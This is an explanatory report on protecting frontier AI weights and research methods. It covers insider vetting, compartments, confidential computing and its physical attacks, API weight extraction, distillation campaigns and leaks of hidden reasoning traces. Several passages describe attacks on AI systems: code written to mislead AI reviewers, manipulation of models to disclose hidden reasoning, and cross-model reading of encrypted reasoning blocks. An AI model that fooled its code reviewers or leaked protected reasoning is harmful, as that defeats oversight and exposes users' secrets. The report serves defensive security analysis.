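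To save engineers' time, Anthropic has Claude help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can write code to mislead AI reviewers, and they consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An AI reviewer can catch ordinary mistakes, but it is a poor substitute for a second person when code handles the model's weights.

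AI models can write code for experiments faster than people can review it. The SL5 draft lets such experiments run without full human review, but only outside the weight enclaves and with limited privileges. Internal AI assistants also need limits on what they can read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a coding assistant with broad access could show an employee material from a project that the employee has no right to see. Giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it would avoid this.

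### What developers say they do

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as a precaution against theft of a model that might help people build biological or other weapons. The company described more than 100 new security controls. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need. It said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". It had run simulated attacks on its own systems but did not publish the results.

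The policy behind these controls covers threats from criminal groups, corporate spies and what Anthropic calls basic insiders. It excludes sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The two-party rule applies to these sophisticated insiders, but because the policy excludes them, Anthropic does not promise that the rule would stop them.

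This exclusion also weakens the promise about outsiders. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, and an attacker with a sophisticated insider's account starts with that insider's access. Anthropic addresses this by requiring a second approver, which makes one compromised account less likely to expose the weights. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept both this two-party rule and the exclusion.

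Press reports in 2025 described a similar tightening of security at OpenAI. The company began to block outbound connections by default, and staff needed approval for each exception. It also restricted sensitive projects to closed groups whose members could discuss the work only with one another.

Google DeepMind bases the security it recommends for a model on what the model can do. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security at roughly RAND's SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These are targets, not descriptions of the company's current defences.

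### The dispute over cloud partners' staff

Anthropic's models also run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025, when Anthropic announced the arrangement with Microsoft, an outside critic argued that hosting the models this way violated Anthropic's own policy. The policy committed Anthropic to being "highly protected" against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. The critic reasoned that an executive at one of the three hosts could order such a team to take the weights. The team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the records of who had entered. The critic thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

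The critic didn't expect this to happen, and estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile in the following year. The critic complained that Anthropic had promised a level of protection it probably didn't have.

Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that it applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but declined to discuss particular partners. Another employee argued that the scenario was out of scope because Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025, and that term could cover people at partner companies. The critic objected that almost any reader would take "insider" to mean someone who works for Anthropic.

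The employee then read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only people with authorised access to the weights, wherever they worked. On this reading, a host's staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation were among the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, but did not know every detail of how it had checked its partners' controls.

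The critic has the better case on the wording. Anthropic's definition of insider risk, in a footnote to the words "internal employees", doesn't mention a host's staff. Whether Anthropic broke its commitment is harder to judge, because that depends on what someone with physical control of a machine can read from it. A defender of the cloud companies replied that Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff can't read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking in.

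Anthropic requires its partners to have access approvals, code review by several people and protections against insiders. These controls work against a dishonest technician but are much weaker against a host whose executives have decided to break the rules, because the host also administers the controls. Protection against the host would require hardware that the host can't override, with attestation to prove what the hardware is running.

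### Vetting the people who remain

A company still has to trust the people it allows near the weights, however few they are. Thiergart and colleagues assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Staff at SenL-1 and SenL-2 sign a standard confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. Staff at SenL-3 must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept further restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

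At every level, staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview candidates and their references. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, a small difference given how much more access SenL-5 staff have. Most of the added protection at the top therefore has to come from closer monitoring and rules about working in pairs. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

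A private employer can ask applicants the same questions the government does, but can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. An intelligence agency might know that an applicant has worked for a foreign intelligence service when the employer has no way to find out. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and list as an open question whether it can ever be enough against the most capable states.

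The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the draft in June without settling the question. The revised text describes two paths. A formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. Companies could adopt the SenL system by themselves, although it would work much better if the government shared information with them.

AI companies may get government help with vetting staff. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed such help as one form of support. Officials had also suggested banning foreign employees from accessing the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the ban out of that month's executive order. Such a ban would exclude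 many trustworthy researchers and would not protect against a citizen who takes a bribe.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing from it three years later, while an early-stage Chinese company was recruiting him (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). A background check at hiring would probably have missed a plan he seems to have formed years afterwards.

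Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding, a Google employee, moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The boundary between Google's network and the employee's private account failed. The material described the chips, hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. At 3 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to 6 megabytes, less than 1 percent of a one-gigabyte daily cap. Drawings would take up more space, but Ding had eleven months to transfer them.

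A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but upheld the trade-secret counts. In September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

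The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). If a theft like that could continue for eleven months at a company with Google's resources, a careful one could presumably last longer. A single prosecution can't show how common such thefts are, since undiscovered ones never reach court.

### Why research methods are harder to contain

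Ding took documents, but a research method can leak without being in a document. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the same method may exist in code, design notes, chat messages, slides and the memories of the people who use it. RAND's SL2 keeps weights off laptops altogether, but no comparable rule is possible for methods, because researchers have to know a method to improve it. They will still remember it after the company cancels their access to its servers.

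Methods also stay valuable for longer than any one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief can apply a stolen method to several generations of models, whereas stolen weights provide only one. But a method is of little use without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, while weights work immediately.

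Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal methods, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Most of the six additions involve watching or talking to people, such as looking over a researcher's shoulder on a train, drawing out details in conversation or questioning a former employee. The specialists they consulted considered human intelligence gathering the most serious category of threat, and judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

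The main defence is the compartment, a group of people and systems that can access one body of secrets but not others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs) for defending against the same five classes of attacker as RAND's scale for model weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | How the company divides its research | Other added measures | Effect on daily work |
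|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Private test versions of AI models | Very small |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers | Small |
| ISL3 | Named compartments, each with its own confidentiality agreement | No personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates compartments, even from administrators | Travel rules, reporting of relationships, review of publications | Changes how the company operates |
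| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive compartments | No remote work on protected methods, living quarters on site | Security comes before keeping systems running |

At ISL4, a foreign agent who gets a job at the company should be able to learn the secrets of only one compartment. This is hard because AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. Someone working on training may need to know how colleagues prepare the data and how others plan to run the finished model. Compartments also mean that fewer colleagues can spot a mistake or object to a bad decision.

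A company doesn't need to protect everything at the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

### What the controls cost researchers

Restricting access to weights should disrupt work only modestly, because most staff never need to read them directly and so few people have to wait for an approver. Anthropic said its rules for reviewing code had not significantly slowed its engineers, but gave no measurements. Restrictions on methods affect far more people, because they limit whom researchers can talk to and where they can work.

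Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not measure the slowdown either. Their levels draw on a workshop and interviews with 20 specialists, only one of whom had expertise in AI research. The specialists largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed sharply over whether the added protection justified measures that would hurt productivity, although both sides generally accepted that the security need was real and the drawbacks were serious.

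Whether strict compartments are worth the delay they cause depends on how likely a theft is and how much of the company's lead it would erase. As a rough calculation, suppose strict compartments slow research by 10 percent, or about 36 days of progress a year, and a theft of the company's best methods would erase an eight-month lead over a rival, or about 243 days. Compartments that prevented every such theft would save more time than they lose only if the chance of one was otherwise above 15 percent a year. If the rival would have discovered the methods independently within two months, the theft would erase only about 61 days of lead, and the threshold would rise to 60 percent. This counts only the commercial lead. A method that made weapons easier to build could justify strict compartments at a much lower chance of theft.

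Strict secrecy makes most sense for a few methods that are dangerous or that rivals are unlikely to find soon. The measures at ISL1 and ISL2 are cheap enough for a company to apply to all its research.

A company could also postpone the most expensive restrictions until it needs them. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but they would have to start work on secure buildings and vetting programmes years earlier. On the current path, AI systems will probably be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

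## Protecting a model on hardware its developer does not control

The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners depended on what people can read from a machine they own. Developers can solve part of this problem by encrypting a model's weights in storage and on the network, so that the host cannot read them there. But a processor has to calculate with the unencrypted numbers, so the server must decrypt both the weights and the user's prompt to run the model. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can then read both from memory.

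Two cryptographic methods can compute on data without exposing it. Fully homomorphic encryption works directly on encrypted data, and multi-party computation divides a calculation among several organisations so that none of them sees the whole. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group, judged both infeasible for AI. They can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

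Developers rely on hardware to protect the model. Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine that the operating system can't read.

### How a developer decides to release the key

A developer can send its encrypted weights to a rented server and keep the decryption key. Before releasing the key, the developer needs evidence that the server's owner will not be able to access the decrypted weights.

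The first protection is memory encryption. The server's central processor (CPU) runs a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that stays inside the chip. The host's administrators can start and stop this virtual machine, but they see only encrypted data if they read its memory. The developer therefore doesn't have to trust the administrators, but it still has to trust the company that designed the CPU and anyone who can open the server's case.

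The developer can't see any of this from a distance, so a dishonest host could run an ordinary virtual machine and call it a confidential one. To prevent this, the chipmaker builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip signs messages with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature against the certificate. The developer has to trust that the chipmaker certifies only genuine chips and that nobody has copied a key out of one.

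As the server loads its software, the chip calculates a digest of each program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip then signs a report containing the digests, and this signed report is the attestation. It usually includes a random number the developer has just sent, so the host can't reuse an old report. Like a code signature, attestation identifies the software but doesn't prove it is safe.

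The developer checks the signature and compares the digests with its list of approved versions. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the attested virtual machine can open. After that, the developer's secrets depend on the approved software, because the developer can't recall a key that someone has copied. Whoever maintains the list or runs the checking service could approve a malicious program.

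Large models also need accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the calculation. A GPU with confidential computing produces its own attestation, and the chips encrypt the data that passes between them. The developer must then trust the GPU's maker as well as the CPU's, and an observer may still learn something from the timing and size of the transfers. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), NVIDIA's documents describe many details of its system only briefly, so outsiders have had to work out parts of it for themselves.

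### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the AI models on its phones and computers. The service protects users' data, including from Apple. As Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains, the user's device checks the certificates of a small group of servers and encrypts each request so that only those servers can read it. The machines that route the request have no key to decrypt it. The servers run only software that Apple has signed, and they have no remote shell, the command line administrators normally use to log in. They delete each request after answering it, and every restart discards the encryption key for the server's storage, so nobody can read what an earlier session left there.

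Apple assumes a skilled attacker might physically break into some of these servers. Before sealing a server, it takes high-resolution images of the components and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple also limits what an attacker could gain from one compromised server. Another company's relay hides the user's internet address, so the attacker can't steer a chosen person's requests to that server. If Apple had 10,000 servers and a device encrypted each request for 20 of them, one compromised server could decrypt about 0.2 percent of requests.

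Spreading requests in this way protects prompts much better than it protects weights, because an attacker who wants one person's prompts has to find the server that handles them, while an attacker who wants the weights can target any server that holds the model.

Apple committed to publishing the software of every production release and recording each release in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Users' devices send data only to servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log. Outside researchers can therefore examine the software that handles requests, run a slightly modified version on a Mac, and collect a reward for finding important flaws. This protection still depends on Apple's device software carrying out the check as described.

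The hardware is harder for outsiders to verify than the software. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) pointed out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what the attestation can guarantee to users. If Apple certified a modified server, a user's device would have no obvious way to tell. According to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young has examined Apple's assertion that its controls over preparing these servers worked between May 2025 and April 2026. The examination gives some assurance about procedures, but researchers can't repeat it as they can an inspection of the software.

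In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, so it now runs some of its models on another company's machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple bases the software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker who obtained one vendor's keys would still lack the other's. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of all hardware in the fleet.

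Confidential computing normally treats the host's software as hostile and relies on the chips to keep it out. Apple also wants that software to be open to inspection, and *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google developed an open-source version for this purpose. At the announcement, Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

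### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, uses a different chain of trust. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes front-end servers in protected environments on AMD CPUs, with the Gemini models running on Google's own accelerators (TPUs). Administrators can't open a shell on either. As in Apple's system, relays run by other companies hide users' internet addresses.

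Anderson and colleagues explain that a user's device encrypts data for a public key already in its software, without itself checking the server's attestation. An internal Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it for a front-end server only if that server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that coordinates tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The user has to trust Google to run both services honestly.

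Anderson and colleagues concluded that this gives users a high level of protection against a rogue employee, but not against Google itself. The company could have Borg Prime approve an altered server that copied users' data elsewhere. They considered some power of this kind unavoidable, since Google also designs the TPUs and could build a leak into the chips.

When Google's system launched in November 2025, outsiders could verify less of it than of Apple's. Google published digests of its server programs in a public ledger. A digest lets someone who has a program confirm that it is the listed version, but doesn't reveal what the program does. Google said later releases would let experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the code.

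In the meantime, users had to rely largely on NCC Group's review, which Google commissioned. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, including 15 on the public summary. They rated their most notable findings as low-risk or hard to exploit. One was a timing weakness in the relay that might reveal who sent a request, although Google replied that traffic from other users makes this difficult. The review did not cover the AMD-based platform that the front-end servers depend on.

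### What the protection costs

Encrypting data as it moves between chips takes time, but the slowdown can be small. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for a company called Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with and without protection on one machine with NVIDIA's B200 GPUs and Intel's confidential computing. Protection reduced the amount of inference the machine could do by about 1 to 3 percent with careful configuration and by 30 to 40 percent with standard inference software. They blamed the larger loss on avoidable settings. To serve the same customers, a company with 1,000 GPUs would need 10 to 30 more in the first case and about 430 to 670 more in the second.

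Part of the slowdown comes from a fixed delay each time the CPU gives the GPU an instruction. Servers process many requests together in a batch, so a larger batch spreads the delay over more requests. The rest depends on how much encrypted traffic passes between GPUs, so a model that exchanges a lot of data among several GPUs tends to slow down more. *EnclaveX* (2026) also found, in tests on the older H200, that the slowdown shrank as batches and inputs grew.

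An operator that plans only for the average loss of throughput could run short of capacity when demand peaks. Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that protection reduced throughput by a fairly stable amount, but that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than it could handle unprotected. The tests used a single machine, so they don't show how protection would affect the performance of a model spread across many.

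### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected environments in Intel's and AMD's current server CPUs. It requires physical access to the server, and the Intel version also requires control of its operating system. A cloud provider has both. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for similar work. Two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier against servers with an older type of memory (The Hacker News, 2025).

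The failure was in the encryption between the CPU and its memory. This encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always looks the same once encrypted, and an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues say Intel changed the design to protect up to a terabyte.

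Researchers recovered secret attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update and that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine. The loss of the Intel keys is more serious because anyone who holds one can sign false attestations for any computer, including one with no protection.

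NVIDIA's protections failed as a result. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the check while running AI workloads without protection. A developer that relied on that check would have sent its decryption key to an unprotected machine.

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no fix, saying that its technology does not cover physical attacks. Intel takes the same view and has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing CPUs. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

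In response, several blockchain services that use the technology, and that often let strangers' computers join their networks, are introducing checks that a server is in a secure data centre or are accepting only individually listed CPUs. Apple's hardware ledger gives it a similar list. These checks keep out a stranger with a stolen key, but they offer little protection when the attacker is the data centre's owner, because the owner's machines are on the list.

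This limits how much confidential computing can help Anthropic in its critic's scenario, where a host's executives send a team to take the weights. The commercial products can protect the weights from a host's administrators working remotely, but the vendors don't promise protection against a team that can open the servers.

Some attacks need no physical access. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's protected environments, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered model weights from patterns in encrypted data. Chipmakers can often fix such flaws with an update, and developers can use attestation to reject any server that hasn't installed it. TEE.fail is harder to deal with because it worked on fully updated machines.

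### What the SL5 draft requires of accelerators

A company aiming for SL5 has to assume that attackers might control the host's software and reach the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even then. The table compares five of their requirements with current commercial accelerators. The entry on encrypted links is based on tests by Asad and Grunseid, and the other entries are based on the draft.

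| Requirement for the accelerator | Current commercial position |
|---|---|
| Decides for itself which memory the host can read | NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the CPU's protected environment |
| Verifies the signature on all code before running it | Blackwell depends on the CPU for code verification too |
| Encrypts its links to other accelerators | Blackwell supports this |
| Resists physical tampering | Vendors exclude physical attacks |
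| Prevents approved operations from being combined to extract data | No mechanism |

TEE.fail shows why the dependence on the CPU matters. Once the researchers had broken the CPU's attestation, they could run workloads unprotected without breaking the GPU's own encryption. Thiergart and colleagues propose giving each accelerator its own identity key, stored where the host can't reach it. The accelerator would block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting any data, and restore access only after encrypting the results.

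Encryption can't protect data inside the cores that do the calculations, so the draft requires physical tamper protection there and in any memory that holds unencrypted data. The chip might respond to tampering by erasing its secrets. The protection has to begin at the design stage, because someone who can alter a chip during manufacturing can add a back door that bypasses all the other defences.

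The problem in the last row might arise if one approved operation copies numbers from one part of memory to another, and a second sends the contents of the destination to the host. Each is harmless in normal use, but a host that controls their order could combine them to extract the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 in which the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence, and the developer no longer has to trust the CPU. The other is to fuse many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. A company could do this without the chipmaker's help, but its software would become more complicated. In their draft, they leave open whether either approach is practical for training or for research into how a model works internally.

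Companies can't add most of these features later, so Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to approach chipmakers during chip design. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and the draft also lists the availability of suitable accelerators by then as an open question.

### A module that runs the model but never outputs its weights

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 specialists and officials, proposes a more specialised device called a secure weight module. It would store an AI model's weights and do all the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant case, with no command for reading the weights out. Companies already protect important cryptographic keys in a similar way with hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that use a key to sign messages but never reveal it.

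A GPU depends on drivers, an operating system and other software, and a flaw in any of these may expose the weights. The proposed module would have none of this software, and its accelerator would perform only the operations that inference requires. One area of memory would hold the weights, which the developer could write only once, and a separate area would hold prompts, intermediate results and responses. Fixed circuits would connect the two so that no weights could pass into the second area. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything else. Gekker and colleagues think that engineers might be able to prove mathematically that such a simple device is secure. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

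Nobody has built a hardware security module for model weights. It would need the power of a full GPU, whereas the chips in existing modules are relatively simple. The largest models also need more than one accelerator, so the module's case would have to enclose several, or multiple modules would need secure links between them. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 percent, and expect the accelerator's design to limit speed more than the security features do.

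The tamper-resistant case also needs new specifications. FIPS 140-3, the existing US standard for cryptographic devices, does not explicitly cover attacks by states. Leading firms estimate that developing protection against such attacks would take 18 months to four years. The designers must also work out how to update the module's firmware without breaking attestation, and decide who holds the keys. In today's protected environments, the chipmaker holds them by default.

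Securing the interface is a separate research problem. Decades of cryptographic research support the claim that a signature doesn't reveal its key, but no comparable theory exists for what a model's responses reveal about the model. The module could return less detail, add noise or watch for suspicious patterns of requests, but a rival might still train an imitation on the responses.

Gekker and colleagues expect a complete module to be several years from production. It would also protect only the copies of the weights stored inside it. Training can't take place there, because it changes the weights continually and they can be written to the module's memory only once. The developer would therefore still need access controls and egress limits to protect the original weights.

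## What the model's responses reveal

Even if a developer fully secures its model's weights, other people can still learn about the model's design, abilities and users from its responses, without breaking into anything.

### Model internals in probability outputs

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and uses these scores to calculate the probabilities for its next token. In early 2024, several APIs showed customers the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which help customers judge how sure a model is of its answer. They also offered a setting called logit bias, which makes chosen tokens more or less likely and can keep a response to a fixed format. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that these two features together revealed some of the model's weights.

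The leak follows from the last step of the calculation, in which the model multiplies a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, by a grid of weights, W, with one row for each token:

scores = W × hidden state

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h, the model's width, is only a few thousand in the LLaMA models, for which Meta publishes the figure. A full set of scores has one number per token, but only h of them are independent. Once a researcher has collected h different sets, every further set is a combination of the earlier ones, so the researcher can find h by counting how many sets it takes to reach that point. The same data reveal W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

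With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered W from two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths but asked the researchers not to publish them.

W is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, 0.4 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers behind it and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. Their result mattered because nobody had extracted any precise information about the weights of a deployed language model before.

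OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The paper suggests several such changes, each with a drawback for customers. A developer could refuse requests that use probabilities and logit bias together, but an attacker could still recover the scores using logit bias alone, at about ten times the cost. Adding noise to the scores makes them less useful to everyone. A limit on logit-bias requests would have to apply across all accounts, because one person can open many, and pooling users' requests this way creates a privacy risk.

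### Copying a model's abilities by distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the responses of another, the teacher. The student's weights are different, but it acquires similar abilities. Developers often distil their own models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The American think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open versions, and notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation.

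Companies can also distil a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The last column of the table assumes 3 kilobytes of text per response.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted | Text collected |
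|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 0.5 gigabytes |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 10 gigabytes |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | 39 gigabytes |

Egress limits can't stop distillation on this scale. The three campaigns together collected about 50 gigabytes, half of one day's allowance under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day. Coding exchanges can be much longer, but even if the exchanges were ten times as long, the text could leave in five days. A tighter cap doesn't help, because it must leave room for responses to customers, and the distiller is a customer. Re-running requests on a trusted copy of the model doesn't help either, because the server is producing the responses it should.

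Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic identified the developers from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own systems. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. The announcement doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. OpenAI had similarly accused DeepSeek earlier that month in a memo to US lawmakers (The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026)), but it has the same commercial interest as Anthropic.

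In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned about companies that spread requests over several routes and switched automatically when a provider blocked one, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The companies also tried to find out whether providers had altered their models to make the responses less useful as training data.

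Anthropic wrote that the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Counting the exchanges can't show that, because it doesn't measure how good the developers' models would have been without them.

### Why distillers want the hidden reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, including dead ends and corrections, before they answer. The reasoning makes better training data than the answer alone, so developers usually show customers only a summary of it or nothing.

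According to a Chinese news report, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic measured how much summarising a model's reasoning limits what a student model can learn from it. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. With summarised reasoning, the student scored 71.8 percent, which is 8.6 points lower, but it still solved most of the problems. Without the student's score before distillation, it is impossible to tell how much of that ability came from Claude.

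A distiller can also try to reconstruct the missing reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes models that write detailed reasoning that could have led to the teacher's answer. They work from the question, the answer and, if available, the teacher's summary. Students trained on this synthetic reasoning did better in mathematics, science and coding than students trained on answers and summaries. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder, but a distiller can still learn a lot from the answers.

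Developers have also had trouble keeping models' reasoning hidden. A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so some APIs send that reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov et al., August 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not tied each block to a single user, conversation or model. A different model from the same company could therefore read a block and disclose its contents.

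This put users' secrets at risk as well as the companies'. Developers had published records of their sessions without realising that the encrypted blocks could contain passwords and personal details. The companies added safeguards, and the original method had stopped working by the end of August.

OpenAI's safeguard stopped customers from moving reasoning directly from one model to another, but did not block an indirect route. The security firm Xint found this route the same month (Becker, 2026, *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*). OpenAI's API shortens long conversations into encrypted items called compactions. These could contain reasoning, and other OpenAI models could still read them. OpenAI deployed a fix on 23 October without disclosing what it had changed, and paid Xint $6,000.

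OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes another effort to extract protected reasoning, which began by early July, a month before Panfilov and colleagues published. The people behind it extracted the reasoning by manipulating interactions with the models, without breaking the encryption or entering a database.

In November, OpenAI reported that attempts to extract hidden reasoning in its internal tests succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). The API now discards hidden reasoning if the customer edits an earlier message, and filters look for reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools. But a test can include only attacks that its designers have thought of, and Xint found its route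 after OpenAI had blocked the previous one.

### What the countermeasures cost honest users

Account verification makes fraudulent accounts harder to open. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers had exploited those most often. Students and independent researchers must now prove more to get access that the company created for them. Verification is also weak against resellers, because the developer checks the reseller but not its customers.

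Query limits are less effective when a distiller spreads its queries across many accounts. In the campaigns Anthropic described, the average account made about 670 exchanges, or 22 a day if a campaign lasted a month. A limit low enough to hinder use at that rate would stop many programmers from doing their jobs.

Limits do less damage when they apply only to suspicious accounts. Anthropic lowers the limits of accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, as 许 reports, and since 24 September 2026 it has charged for requests that its safeguards block. It charges only where a safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. On a service with ten million requests a day, a safeguard just under that threshold would still block nearly 10,000 legitimate requests, and users would be charged for them.

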